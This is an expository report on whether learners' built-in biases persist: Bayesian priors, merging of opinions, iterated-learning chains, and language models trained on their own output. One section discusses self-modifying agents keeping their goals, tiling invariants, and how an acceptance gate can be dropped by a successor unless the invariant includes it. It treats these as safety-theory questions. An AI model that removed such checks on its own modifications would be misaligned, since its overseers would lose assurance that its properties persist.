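# Do built-in inductive biases survive further learning and self-modification?

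## What a built-in inductive bias is and what it means for it to persist

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits its data equally well. The learner can be a statistical procedure, a neural network or a program that chooses actions. Its bias can lie in the probabilities it starts with, in the limits on what it can represent or, stretching the term a little, in its goal. In early machine-learning systems the bias stayed fixed once learning began, so its persistence was rarely in question. For a system that keeps learning for a long time, the question is whether the assumptions its designers gave it will still be in force later, and what would have to be true for anyone to guarantee that. The question is harder to answer if the system can also rewrite parts of itself.

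The usual definition comes from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*. A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that one must add to the observed data for the learner's outputs to follow logically. *Inductive Bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of a program that sees one white swan and then predicts that every swan will be white. This prediction doesn't follow from the observation alone, but it does follow if one adds the premise "all swans are the same colour", so that premise is the program's bias. Mitchell's definition attributes the premise to the program based on its predictions, even if the premise appears nowhere in the code.

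Riddle's (1998) lecture notes define inductive bias formally. Write L(x, D) for the label that a learner L assigns to a new instance x after training on data D. The bias of L is any minimal set of assertions B such that B, D and the description of x together entail L(x, D), whatever concept the learner is trying to learn. Candidate elimination, an early algorithm, keeps every hypothesis that agrees with the examples so far. Its entire bias is the assertion that the true concept is in its initial set of hypotheses. If the true concept is among the remaining hypotheses and they all give x the same label, then that label follows logically.

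A probabilistic learner's bias is its prior, the probabilities it assigns before it sees any data. In Yudkowsky's example, someone draws three red balls from an urn of ten without putting them back. An observer who knew beforehand that the urn held five red and five white balls now expects red with probability 2/7. A second observer believed that each ball had been coloured red with the same unknown probability, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and now expects red with probability 4/5. Both would have said 1/2 before the first draw. A third observer believes that a monkey filled the urn, picking red with probability 1/4 each time independently of the rest. This observer expects red with probability 1/4 both before and after the draws, and will never learn anything about the remaining balls from the ones drawn.

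### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

Now suppose the monkey picks red and white with equal odds. Every sequence of colours is then equally likely, and past draws don't help predict the next one. The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s, compare learners using an average that likewise gives every possibility equal weight.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a version small enough to check by hand. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and tries to predict each time, from the mornings before, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. A prediction method must fix a guess for each of seven situations (one before the first morning, two before the second, four before the third), so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible methods. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake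 in three histories, two in another three, and three in the last. Its average error rate over the eight histories is therefore one half, even if it always predicts the opposite of what has happened so far. The general theorems extend this to classification. All learning algorithms have the same expected error when averaged uniformly over every way of labelling the instances that the learner has not yet seen.

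The result depends heavily on averaging uniformly over problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 objection by Rao and colleagues that a uniform average describes a universe in which learning is impossible, so it is no surprise that all learners perform equally there. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, uses the uniform distribution as a tool and denies that he ever recommended it as a belief about the world. He concludes from the mathematics that a learner's expected performance is an inner product of two lists of numbers, one describing the algorithm and the other giving the probability of each possible problem. A learner does well to the extent that the two line up. He adds that merely observing that the real world is not uniform does not help, since that leaves open which algorithm would perform best in it.

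Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject Wolpert's stronger claim that all algorithms are equivalent before the data come in, because they think he has never justified the average it relies on. They keep a weaker result that needs no average. Any procedure that maps data alone to conclusions does badly in some situation where another such procedure does well. So a learner needs a bias, but no bias suits every situation. Yudkowsky draws the corollary that a mistaken bias leaves a learner worse off than having none. Proof that a bias will last forever is therefore good news only if the bias is right.

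### Where a bias can sit

A bias is most explicit in the prior, but it can also lie in the hypothesis class, the set of predictors the learner can output. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, imagine a learner that has to work out which blocks stay put on a table. It sees a small blue cube, which stays put, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. If it favours size and colour in its descriptions, it may conclude that small blue blocks are stable; if it uses only shape, it will conclude that cubes are. Both conclusions fit the data equally well, but they give different predictions for a small blue sphere. If the learner had no way to describe shape, it could not learn the rule about cubes from any number of blocks. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, called this a fundamental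 difficulty for learners with a fixed language. They proposed a framework in which the learner extends its own language, so the idea that a learner might alter its own bias is about as old as the study of bias.

In a neural network, much of the bias lies in the architecture, the arrangement of its units and connections. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, found that language models favour sequences of low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning sequences that a short computer program could produce, even with random weights, before any training. They argue that real problems also tend to generate low-complexity data, and that this match partly explains why a few architectures work on so many different tasks.

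The update rule that moves a learner from one state to the next also has a bias. Gordon and desJardins call this procedural bias. It covers the order in which the learner tries hypotheses, a preference for simple ones, and how many it considers at once.

A utility function, the rule an agent uses to score possible histories, belongs on the list even though it does not select among generalisations and so is not an inductive bias by Mitchell's definition. Designers supply it at the start, no amount of data can contradict it, and an agent that can change itself uses it to judge every change it considers. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) coined the title's term for any property with several possible settings, each of which would lead a self-modifying system to keep it. In his example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because the results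 would be terrible by his present values. For the same reason, a machine that wants only paperclips would refuse a pill that would make it stop wanting them.

According to Yudkowsky, a system that misunderstands general relativity will probably correct itself as it becomes more capable, but one with the wrong goal will not. He thinks that, by default, a system also won't correct a wrong prior or a wrong decision theory, the rules it uses to choose based on its beliefs and goals. Paul Christiano, commenting on the same page, agreed that such settings do not correct themselves but disputed how much depends on getting them right at the outset. A designer could instead build a system that defers to human judgement about its prior and decision theory. That system's deference has to persist so that people can replace the starting prior, as the design intends.

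The cases in this report concern whether a particular property of a learner, such as a symmetry or a goal, still holds after many changes. "The bias" can also mean the learner's entire disposition to respond to every possible course of events, in which case it persists by definition. Gordon and desJardins remark that a system for shifting bias "is itself just another bias", since a single-level program could produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky went further in a comment under his 2007 post, writing that priors never update and that even an AI that rewrites its own source code has, from a Bayesian point of view, one prior over sequences of observations, which already includes all the rewriting. This seems right as a redescription, but it doesn't help anyone work out whether a particular property will persist.

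### Four senses of persistence

A claim that a bias persists can mean any of four things. The exact property may remain, for instance the same utility function symbol for symbol. The property may remain approximately, or with high probability. The bias may still shape what the learner does. Or the learner may judge, by its present standards, that it should keep the bias. A bias can easily persist in some of these senses but not others.

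A prior can stay unchanged while its influence shrinks. Two people who start with different priors about a coin, neither of which rules out the truth, will make nearly the same forecasts after ten thousand tosses. A built-in property can also continue to influence behavior after it has been removed. An agent might replace its utility function with a long table of the actions the function would have chosen, and an observer couldn't tell the difference in the situations the table covers.

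An agent may endorse its present bias, in the sense of finding it acceptable, and still give it up later. A satisficer, for example, accepts any plan whose expected utility clears some threshold. It will approve of building another satisficer, but it may also approve of building a maximiser, which always takes the best plan available, because it expects the maximiser's results to clear the threshold too. LessWrong's entry on *reflective stability* therefore classes a satisficer as reflectively consistent, because it approves of successors like itself, but not reflectively stable, because stability would require it to build only successors like itself.

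A learner can also keep a bias it does not endorse, simply because it has no way to change it. Abram Demski's *Reflective Bayesianism* argues that many Bayesians could be in this position, although Yudkowsky expects a Bayesian's prior to endorse itself. Demski grants that someone who has written out another probability distribution in full, and thinks it better than their own, should simply adopt it. But one can believe that a source knows more without knowing what it will say. If a task depends on the prime factors of a large number, a reasoner who has not computed them can sensibly prefer a distribution whose definition includes running a good factoring program. The disagreement is largely about computation. A reasoner with unlimited time to think would gain nothing from the factoring program, but a real one can gain by replacing its beliefs with better-computed ones. Demski extends the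 point to goals. Gandhi's refusal shows that agents will resist arbitrary changes to their values, but it does not rule out changes they would welcome.

### The form of a guarantee

Most guarantees of persistence are proofs by induction. Let P be the property and s₀ the learner as its designers built it. The proof shows that P holds of s₀, and that for every permitted change from a state s to a state s′, if P holds of s, it also holds of s′. P therefore holds after any number of permitted changes, and nobody has to know in advance what those changes will be. A property that meets the second condition is called an invariant.

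Researchers who study self-modifying agents say that such properties "tile". According to Demski's *seeking collaborators*, a set of properties tiles if its presence in both an agent and its successor guarantees that no self-modification will alter it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results of this type for agents that maximise expected utility.

Whether P persists depends on which changes are permitted. Suppose an agent may adopt any new version of its code that passes an acceptance gate, a test that checks for P. If P does not require the gate, the agent can adopt a version that has P but no gate, and nothing then ensures that the next version has P. So the invariant has to include the mechanism that enforces it. Even then, the proof does not cover changes outside the permitted set, such as a hardware fault or an engineer's edit to the code.

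Approximate preservation is much weaker than exact preservation. If each change has an independent 0.1% chance of destroying the property, the property has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of surviving 1,000 changes, and it is almost certain to be lost within 10,000. Keeping the total risk over 1,000 changes to 1% would require a risk of about 0.001% per change.

This is why Yudkowsky, writing in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* about agents that rely on something like proof, asked only that the total probability of catastrophic failure have no significant component that arises independently at each self-modification, rather than asking for absolute safety. A doubt that all the steps share is far less harmful. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms behind every proof are wrong, that 1% counts once, however many proofs the agent writes. It also helps if the risk shrinks with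 each change. If it is 1% at the first change, 0.1% at the second, 0.01% at the third and so on, the total never exceeds about 1.1%.

The same arithmetic applies when a property wears away gradually. If a test allows each new version to raise some parameter by up to 0.1% over the last, a thousand versions can all pass while the parameter grows to 2.7 times its starting value. Detecting this drift requires comparing the current learner with the original.

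The eight cases below run roughly in order of how much of itself the learner can change, from a Bayesian learner that only updates on data to language-model agents that edit their own code.

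## A Bayesian learner, alone and in a chain of learners

The simplest of the eight cases is a Bayesian learner that does nothing except update on data. It has a prior and a single rule for changing its mind, conditionalization, and it has no means of changing the rule. When it learns that an event E has happened, its new probability for any event A is its old probability for A given E:

P_new(A) = P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E)

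In effect, the learner sets the probability of every possibility that E excludes to zero and scales up the probabilities of the others by a common factor, so any two remaining possibilities keep the same relative odds.

An event with probability 0 therefore keeps that probability under conditionalization. "A and E" cannot be more probable than A, so the numerator is 0 whatever E is. An event with probability 1 keeps its probability too, since its opposite has probability 0. Likelihoods are also invariants of conditionalization. A likelihood is the probability P(d | h) that a hypothesis h gives to data d. For example, the hypothesis that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, independently on each toss, gives heads a probability of 0.7 on the next toss whether the learner has seen ten tosses or ten thousand. The data change only the weight that the learner puts on the hypothesis. One observer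 in the urn example had put all his probability on a single hypothesis about the monkey, so he could learn nothing from the draws.

The prior odds between two live hypotheses also persist, though less visibly. If the observations are independent given each hypothesis, then at any point

log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios

The prior contributes a constant to this sum, and each observation adds a new term. The constant usually becomes a smaller and smaller part of the total.

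### How data outweigh a prior

A Beta(a, b) prior over a coin's chance of heads has the same effect as having already seen a heads and b tails. After k heads in n real tosses, the learner's probability of heads on the next toss is (a + k)/(a + b + n). Learners with the priors Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) both start at 0.5, but the second is far more confident. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, their probabilities are 701/1,002 = 0.700 and 750/1,100 = 0.682. After 7,000 heads in 10,000, they are 0.700 and 0.698. The second learner's hundred imaginary tosses are still in the formula, but they now have little effect on its estimate.

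David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. It concerns two learners who see the same data and have priors P and Q over endless sequences of observations. Total variation distance measures their disagreement as the largest gap between their probabilities for any event. If every event with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q, then, with Q-probability 1, the distance between their forecasts of the entire future shrinks to zero. This condition is called absolute continuity of Q with respect to P. If it holds in both directions, both learners are sure that they will come to agree. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the condition as the two learners agreeing on what events are possible.

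The proof in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture with worked simulations, tracks Zₙ, the probability that Q gave to the first n observations divided by the probability that P gave to them. Under P, this ratio is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. Absolute continuity guarantees that the ratio converges to a finite limit, which is above zero with probability one under Q. If the learners still disagreed substantially about the future, later observations would keep changing the ratio, so once it has almost stopped changing, their forecasts must be close.

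Bayesian learners with different priors can take a long time to agree. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic with the prior Beta(1, 8) and an optimist with the prior Beta(8, 1), who initially give heads probabilities of 0.11 and 0.89. They watch a coin whose true chance of heads is 0.65. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about 0.01. Their forecasts of the whole future are still 0.23 apart, down from 0.99, because they disagree about events such as whether the long-run frequency of heads will exceed a particular value. In another simulation, each run draws the coin's chance of heads from the sceptic's prior. The average distance between their forecasts of the whole future is 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. The distance falls most slowly for coins that almost never land heads, because the optimist's prior gives such coins very little weight.

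Without absolute continuity, learners may never merge. A learner certain that a coin's chance of heads is 0.30 and another certain that it is 0.75 will differ by 0.45 about every toss forever. The condition can also fail for learners who seem to nearly agree. Suppose one learner expects independent measurements that scatter around 0 with unit variance, and another expects the same scatter but with the m-th measurement centred on 2/√m. By the ten-thousandth measurement the two centres are only 0.02 apart, yet the learners' forecasts of the whole future remain at the maximum distance of 1, because the many small differences still ahead would eventually be enough to tell the two theories apart. If the centres were at 2/m instead, the differences would shrink fast enough for the learners to merge.

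Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, argue that rationality does not require absolute continuity. In large spaces of possibilities, every prior must give probability 0 to some events that could happen, and there is no single prior with respect to which all the others are absolutely continuous. The condition is also a poor measure of how much two people disagree. It allows them to give an event probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, but not 0.000001 and 0.

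Shared evidence can even make two Bayesians disagree more. In an example that Nielsen and Stewart adapt from work on imprecise probabilities, two people agree that a coin is fair and give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 to an unrelated claim G. Both give probability 1/2 to a "match", in which G is true and the coin lands heads or G is false and it lands tails. When both see the coin land heads, their probabilities for a match become 0.1 and 0.9. More evidence about G could bring their probabilities back together, unless they had started with probabilities of 0 and 1 for G.

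The phrase "with Q-probability 1" is a weaker assurance than it looks. Clark Glymour pointed out that a related theorem, on convergence to the truth, proves only that Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth, not that they will reach it. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply to the coin with a 0.65 chance of heads, for example, because any Beta prior gives probability 0 to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65. The sceptic and the optimist do merge, but proving it requires a different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

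For a coin this gap is harmless, but in models with infinitely many unknowns it can matter a great deal, as Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986. Joseph Doob had proved in 1949 that a learner's posterior concentrates on the true parameter value, except perhaps for a set of values with prior probability 0. Diaconis and Freedman studied what can happen at individual values. QuantEcon describes one of their cases, in which a learner estimates the location of a quantity from noisy measurements without knowing the shape of the noise, using a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over distributions. The posterior can then fail to concentrate on the true location however many measurements arrive, even though the prior gave some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. A designer who wants data to be able to correct a prior therefore has to do more than avoid obvious zero probabilities.

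### Why a learner endorses its own probabilities

A Bayesian learner can still approve of its prior even as that prior loses influence. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probability once the outcome is known, and it is proper if a learner minimises its expected penalty by reporting the probability it holds. Squared error is proper. For example, a learner that gives rain a probability of 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 0.6 would raise this to 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22. In general, a learner that holds probability p and reports r expects a penalty of p(1 − p) + (r − p)², which is lowest when r equals p.

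The same reasoning applies to an entire prior. If the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happens, a learner with prior P expects any different prior Q to do worse than P by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P. The learner will therefore refuse to swap P for any other prior that it can inspect in full.

Every prior passes this test, so passing is no evidence that a prior is good. A person who gives rain a probability of 0.3 expects a penalty of 0.21 from reporting 0.3 and 0.37 from reporting 0.7, so they prefer their own probability just as the person at 0.7 does. The conclusion also depends on the scoring rule. Under absolute error, which is not proper, the person at 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 from reporting 1. A learner that judged its beliefs by absolute error would want to replace its 0.7 with 1, and after that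 conditionalization could never lower the probability. Finally, the argument compares only probabilities the learner can already see, so it gives no reason to refuse a better-informed source such as Demski's factoring program.

Scoring rules explain why a learner endorses its current probabilities. The philosopher David Lewis devised a separate argument, the diachronic Dutch book, for endorsing the rule that will change those probabilities. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and a diachronic one spreads the bets over time.

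Suppose a student thinks it equally likely that a letter will or won't arrive today, and that a letter, if it comes, has a 0.8 chance of being an acceptance. She also plans to lower that probability to 0.6 when she sees the envelope, so she plans to violate conditionalization. A bookmaker who knows her plan sells her a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if the letter is an acceptance, with a refund if no letter comes. He also sells her, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if a letter comes. She considers both prices fair. If no letter comes, she gets her 80 cents back and loses the 10 cents she paid for the other ticket. If a letter comes, she collects 20 cents, and the bookmaker buys back the acceptance ticket for 60 cents, which she now considers fair. She has then spent 90 cents and received 80, so she loses 10 cents in this case too. If she had planned to move up from 0.8, the bookmaker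 could have reversed the bets.

David Christensen objects that a bookmaker can profit in the same way from two people who disagree, by buying from one and selling to the other, yet nobody concludes that either is irrational. It isn't obvious why a person's opinions on Monday should fit her opinions on Tuesday any more closely than they fit her husband's. The objection seems weaker for a learner that pursues one goal over time, since it pays for both days' bets. Even then, the bookmaker has to know in advance how the learner plans to revise its opinions, so the betting argument counts against a policy of departing from conditionalization but doesn't rule out an unplanned change of mind.

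Under the Reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, a person's present probability for A, given that her later probability for A will be r, should also be r. Her present probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. If her probability is 0.7, for example, she can expect a test result to move it to 0.9 or 0.5 with equal chances. If she expected both results to raise her probability, it should already be higher.

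The standard objection is that people can foresee changes in their beliefs that aren't improvements. Christensen imagined a drug that makes people certain they can fly. Someone who knows he is about to take it should not conclude that he will be able to fly. William Talbott's example was ordinary forgetting. A person who is sure what she had for dinner tonight, and expects to be unsure in a year, has no reason to be unsure now. A natural repair is to restrict Reflection to changes the learner expects to come from conditionalizing on evidence. The restricted version follows from the probability axioms, but it assumes that the update rule will stay in force. A learner that can rewrite its update rule needs some other reason to trust its later beliefs.

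### A chain of learners returns to the prior

A lone Bayesian learner accumulates evidence. In a chain, each learner teaches one successor, who starts from the original prior and learns only from that lesson. Psychologists call this iterated learning and use it to model how languages pass from one generation to the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, assumed that every learner has the same prior, knows how reliable the lessons are, and adopts a hypothesis by sampling from its posterior. If the posterior gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.3, for example, the learner adopts it 30% of the time. They proved that, as the chain grows longer, the probability that a learner adopts a given hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability. They studied learners who sample partly because people's choices often track probabilities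 in this way.

Suppose there are two hypotheses, A with prior probability 0.8 and B with 0.2. A learner who holds A teaches its successor by producing one observation, which is "a" with probability 0.9 and "b" otherwise. A learner who holds B produces "b" with probability 0.9 and "a" otherwise. A successor who sees "a" has a posterior for A of 0.72/0.74 = 0.973, and one who sees "b" has a posterior for A of 0.08/0.26 = 0.308. If successors adopt each hypothesis with its posterior probability, then averaging over the teacher's possible observations gives a probability of adopting A of 0.906 for the successor of an A-holder and 0.374 for the successor of a B-holder.

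| Successors after the first learner | Chance of A if the first learner held A | Chance of A if the first learner held B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.906 | 0.374 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.573 |
| 3 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| 5 | 0.809 | 0.766 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.799 |

Both columns approach 0.8 because the prior is the only distribution that a round of teaching leaves unchanged. If a teacher draws a hypothesis from the prior and then an observation from that hypothesis, the posterior is the distribution of the teacher's hypothesis given the observation. A successor who sees the observation and samples from the posterior draws a new hypothesis from that same distribution, so the joint distribution of hypotheses and observations doesn't change. Griffiths and Kalish point out that statisticians use the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw from distributions that are hard to sample directly.

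If B is true and a lone learner sees nine "b"s and one "a", the odds in favour of B rise to more than ten million to one. But ten generations down a chain that began with B, the chance of finding B is only about 0.2, as it would be if nobody had ever taught it. This is because every learner in the chain applies the prior again, while the first learner's knowledge enters only once.

More reliable lessons slow this process, but the limit is still 0.8. At 90% reliability, the gap between the current distribution and the prior roughly halves with each generation. At 99%, it takes about 11 generations to halve. The theorem requires that the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other. Perfectly reliable lessons would violate this condition, because every successor would adopt its teacher's hypothesis and the first learner's hypothesis would last forever.

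Human chains behave in a broadly similar way. Chazelle and Wang's *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* describes a 1932 experiment in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had one person draw an owl from memory, showed that drawing to the next person, and so on. After 20 rounds the owl had become a cat. In a later experiment, the first participant saw points scattered around a descending line, tried to reproduce them from memory, and passed the result on. After nine rounds the points lay around an ascending line. The method fails if one person does every round, because that person remembers the earlier ones.

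The assumption that all learners share one prior matters. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*, a modelling study of language change, cites earlier work which found that stronger biases tend to dominate when learners with different biases share a chain. A few learners with extreme priors can then have a disproportionately large effect on the outcome.

Chazelle and Wang proved that a chain can preserve what the first teacher taught if the lessons slowly get longer. The necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the learner's position in the chain. For the two hypotheses above, their formula gives lesson lengths that ensure at least a 99% probability that B is never lost. The first learner needs 44 observations, the thousandth needs 87 and the millionth needs 130. The proof works because the chance of losing B shrinks with each generation as the lessons get longer, whereas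 it would stay constant if their length were fixed.

### Learners that choose the most probable hypothesis

If each learner adopts the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, the prior alone no longer determines the outcome. In the example, a successor who sees "a" adopts A, and one who sees "b" adopts B, since A's posterior is then only 0.308. One lesson in ten is wrong, and a wrong lesson is as likely to turn a B-holder's successor to A as the reverse, so the probability that a learner holds A settles at 0.5. Griffiths and Kalish showed that any prior for A between 0.5 and 0.9 gives the same result. Above 0.9, A remains more probable than B even after a "b", so every successor adopts A whatever the teacher believed.

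Choosing the most probable hypothesis can also magnify a slight bias. Suppose half of all lessons concern matters on which A and B agree, and so can't help a learner choose between them. The other half are 90% reliable, as before. A learner who gets an uninformative lesson follows the prior and adopts A, even if the prior favours A only by 0.51 to 0.49. Along the chain, the probability that a learner adopts A then settles at about 0.92. If the learners sampled instead, it would settle at 0.51.

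Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, used this effect to argue that weak biases in individual learners can produce strong universals, features that all or nearly all human languages share. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes that the strength of a constraint on learning may be unrelated to how strongly it shows up across languages. Similarly, in any chain of learners, a pattern that dominates the later output may come from a bias that was barely measurable in any single learner.

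### Language models that learn from their own output

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), Ren, Guo and colleagues applied this theory to language models that learn from text produced by earlier copies of themselves. They state that a chain of learners who choose the most probable hypothesis will end up certain of a single hypothesis, at a peak of the prior. This looks too strong as a general claim, because with the reliable lessons and the 0.8 prior above, learners keep switching between A and B forever. Griffiths and Kalish concluded only that such chains tend to favour hypotheses near the prior's peak, by an amount that depends on the hypotheses and the noise.

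The experiments give the theory some support, though on models that are now well out of date, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral. In one task, the model had to infer a rule for which of five objects would switch on a light. It wrote a rule, generated new examples from it, and passed them to a fresh copy of itself. Over successive generations, the model's probabilities concentrated on very few of the 243 possible rules.

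Ren and colleagues then introduced a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding an irrelevant line to the prompt about turning the screen off after the experiment. They tried six versions of the prompt, with biases of different strengths. When the true rule produced only weak evidence against the bias, five of the six versions made the model nearly certain that the screen did not switch on the light.

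They also tested whether a filter could control the drift. The chain started from eight examples that fitted two rules equally well, one of which had the screen "off". Without a filter, an older version of GPT-3.5 ended with rules that correctly predicted an average of 4.8 of the eight examples. With a filter that used an outside program to check proposed rules against those examples, the average rose to 7.7. But the share of runs that ended with the screen "off" also rose, from 70% to 80%, and it did not fall for any of the other three model versions. The filter only checked that rules fitted the examples, and the rule favoured by the planted bias already did.

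A filter works better if it targets the bias itself. When Ren and colleagues had a model invent acronyms, it drifted towards acronyms that are also common words. Their share rose from 8 of 20 in the starting set to about 97%. A filter that passed on only uncommon acronyms held the share to 34%. In another experiment, they changed a model's weights through repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The model wrote the answers itself, and another language model ranked them for helpfulness. The answers grew steadily longer. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth, but pushing too hard for brevity made the answers less helpful. Both remedies required the researchers to know which bias to look for.

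Learning from a predecessor's output can also destroy variety through chance alone. For example, each model in a chain might simply reproduce the word frequencies in a sample of its predecessor's output. A word that makes up 1% of that output will be missing from about 37% of 100-word samples. A model trained on one of those samples gives the word probability 0, and no later model in the chain can recover it. If the samples stay the same size, one word will eventually displace all the others. Ren and colleagues compare the narrowing in their own chains to the "recursion curse" that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in 2023 for models trained on model output.

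The outcome changes if every generation also sees the original data. For Bayesians who sample, those data in effect become part of the prior, so the chain converges to the posterior that a lone learner would reach from them. Suppose every learner in the two-hypothesis chain sees the same three original observations, all "b", along with its teacher's lesson. The chain then settles at a probability of about 0.005 for A, instead of the 0.8 it would reach without the original data.

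## A learner whose prior turns out to be wrong

Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 30% of the time or 70% of the time, and gives each a probability of one half. The coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same factor. After 515 heads and 485 tails, an unremarkable result for a fair coin, the odds are about 110 billion to one in favour of 70%, and the learner expects heads on the next toss with probability 0.70. Later, tails will pull ahead by just as much, and the learner will be equally sure of 30%. Even though it applies conditionalization correctly every time, it will keep switching between the two hypotheses forever.

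If the two hypotheses had been 30% and 75%, the learner would have settled on 30%, which is closer to the truth. More generally, when no hypothesis is true, the posterior usually concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real source of the data, and it may alternate between them if several tie (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010, *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*). These hypotheses can still be badly wrong about the quantity the learner cares about, and they may not even give the best predictions. Conditioning can't take the learner beyond these hypotheses because, as Gelman and Shalizi put it, the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known".

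### Checking the model against the data

Gelman and Shalizi borrow a distinction from economics, between an agent and the principal it works for. Their agent is an idealised Bayesian learner that is certain one of its hypotheses is exactly true. The principal is the statistician who set it up and who usually believes that all the hypotheses are false. The statistician, unlike the agent, can therefore ask whether the whole set is any good.

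Gelman and Shalizi recommend the posterior predictive check. The statistician fits the model, uses it to simulate many artificial data sets, and compares these with the real one. In the coin example, the fitted model assigns almost all its probability to 70% heads, so its simulated runs of 1,000 tosses contain about 700 heads, give or take about 14, while the real run contained 515. The statistician can see that the model is wrong without having an alternative. They compare this to physics around 1900, when physicists knew that Newtonian theory had problems before anyone had developed relativity or quantum mechanics.

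Suppose the statistician switches to a Beta(1, 1) prior, which covers every possible chance of heads. This model fits the fair coin well, but it would fail on a machine that strictly alternated heads and tails. After 20 tosses from the machine, ten of them heads, the model forecasts heads with probability 0.5, and more data would only concentrate its posterior around 0.5. Its simulated runs also contain about ten heads, so checking the number of heads reveals no problem. Checking the number of switches between heads and tails reveals the failure, because the machine's run has all 19 possible switches, which only about one simulated run in 730,000 would match. Passing a check is therefore good evidence for a model only if a wrong model would probably have failed it.

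Gelman and his colleagues revised their model of American voters several times. The first model let states differ in how Republican they were but assumed that income had the same effect on voting everywhere. Graphs of the fitted curves against the survey data showed that this was wrong. When they let the effect of income vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election they wanted estimates for separate ethnic groups, and the second model failed too, so they allowed curves of more complicated shapes. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

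Gelman and Shalizi argue that, however many models they think of, there are always others they haven't, so putting all three in the prior from the start, as a committed Bayesian could recommend, would still leave some out. Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis doesn't solve the problem, because the learner would have to choose how probable the data are under it, and that choice can change the posterior substantially. They also distrust the probabilities of whole models, which can depend heavily on the width of a prior. Suppose one model fixes an effect at zero and another gives it a broad prior. Making that prior a hundred times wider may hardly change the estimate of the effect, yet it makes the second model look about a hundred times less probable relative to the first.

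Gelman and Shalizi treat the prior as a testable assumption that can be replaced, useful mainly because it makes estimates less sensitive to noise in the data. But the statistician still decides which graphs to draw, which discrepancies matter and what to try next, and those decisions are also biased. Since the method has no fixed rule for choosing a replacement model, nobody can prove much about where a long series of replacements will end up.

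### A prior over priors

Another approach is to learn the prior from data. The philosopher Nelson Goodman imagined a stack of bags of marbles. Someone empties several and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. She then draws one black marble from a new bag and concludes that the rest of that bag is black too. One marble would normally be poor evidence for this, but she has learned from the earlier bags that each bag holds marbles of only one colour. Goodman called such higher-level generalisations overhypotheses.

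Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, turned this into a model with three levels. At the bottom is the proportion of black marbles in each bag. Above it are two numbers that describe the whole stack: β, the average proportion of black, and α, which is small if each bag tends to be uniform and large if every bag has much the same mixture. At the top is a fixed prior over α and β. After one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next is black is

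(αβ + 1)/(α + 1)

If the learner has inferred from earlier bags that α is about 0.1 and β is 0.5, this comes to 0.95. If it has inferred that every bag is about a quarter black, so that α is 20, say, and β is 0.25, this comes to 0.29. A conventional Bayesian with α fixed at 2 and β at 0.5 would answer 0.67 in both cases, because the earlier bags could not change its expectations about a new one.

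People seem to reason in a similar way. In a 1983 experiment, the psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues asked people to imagine meeting a brown-skinned, obese member of an unfamiliar island tribe. Participants concluded that most of the tribe were brown-skinned but not that most were obese, and explained that skin colour varies little within a tribe while weight varies a lot.

A bias that looks innate may have been learned early. In one simulation by Kemp and colleagues, the learner saw only two marbles from each of 32 bags, mostly mixed pairs, and became surer about the stack as a whole than about any individual bag. Young children expect objects with the same name to have the same shape, and other researchers have trained children in a laboratory to develop this expectation earlier than usual.

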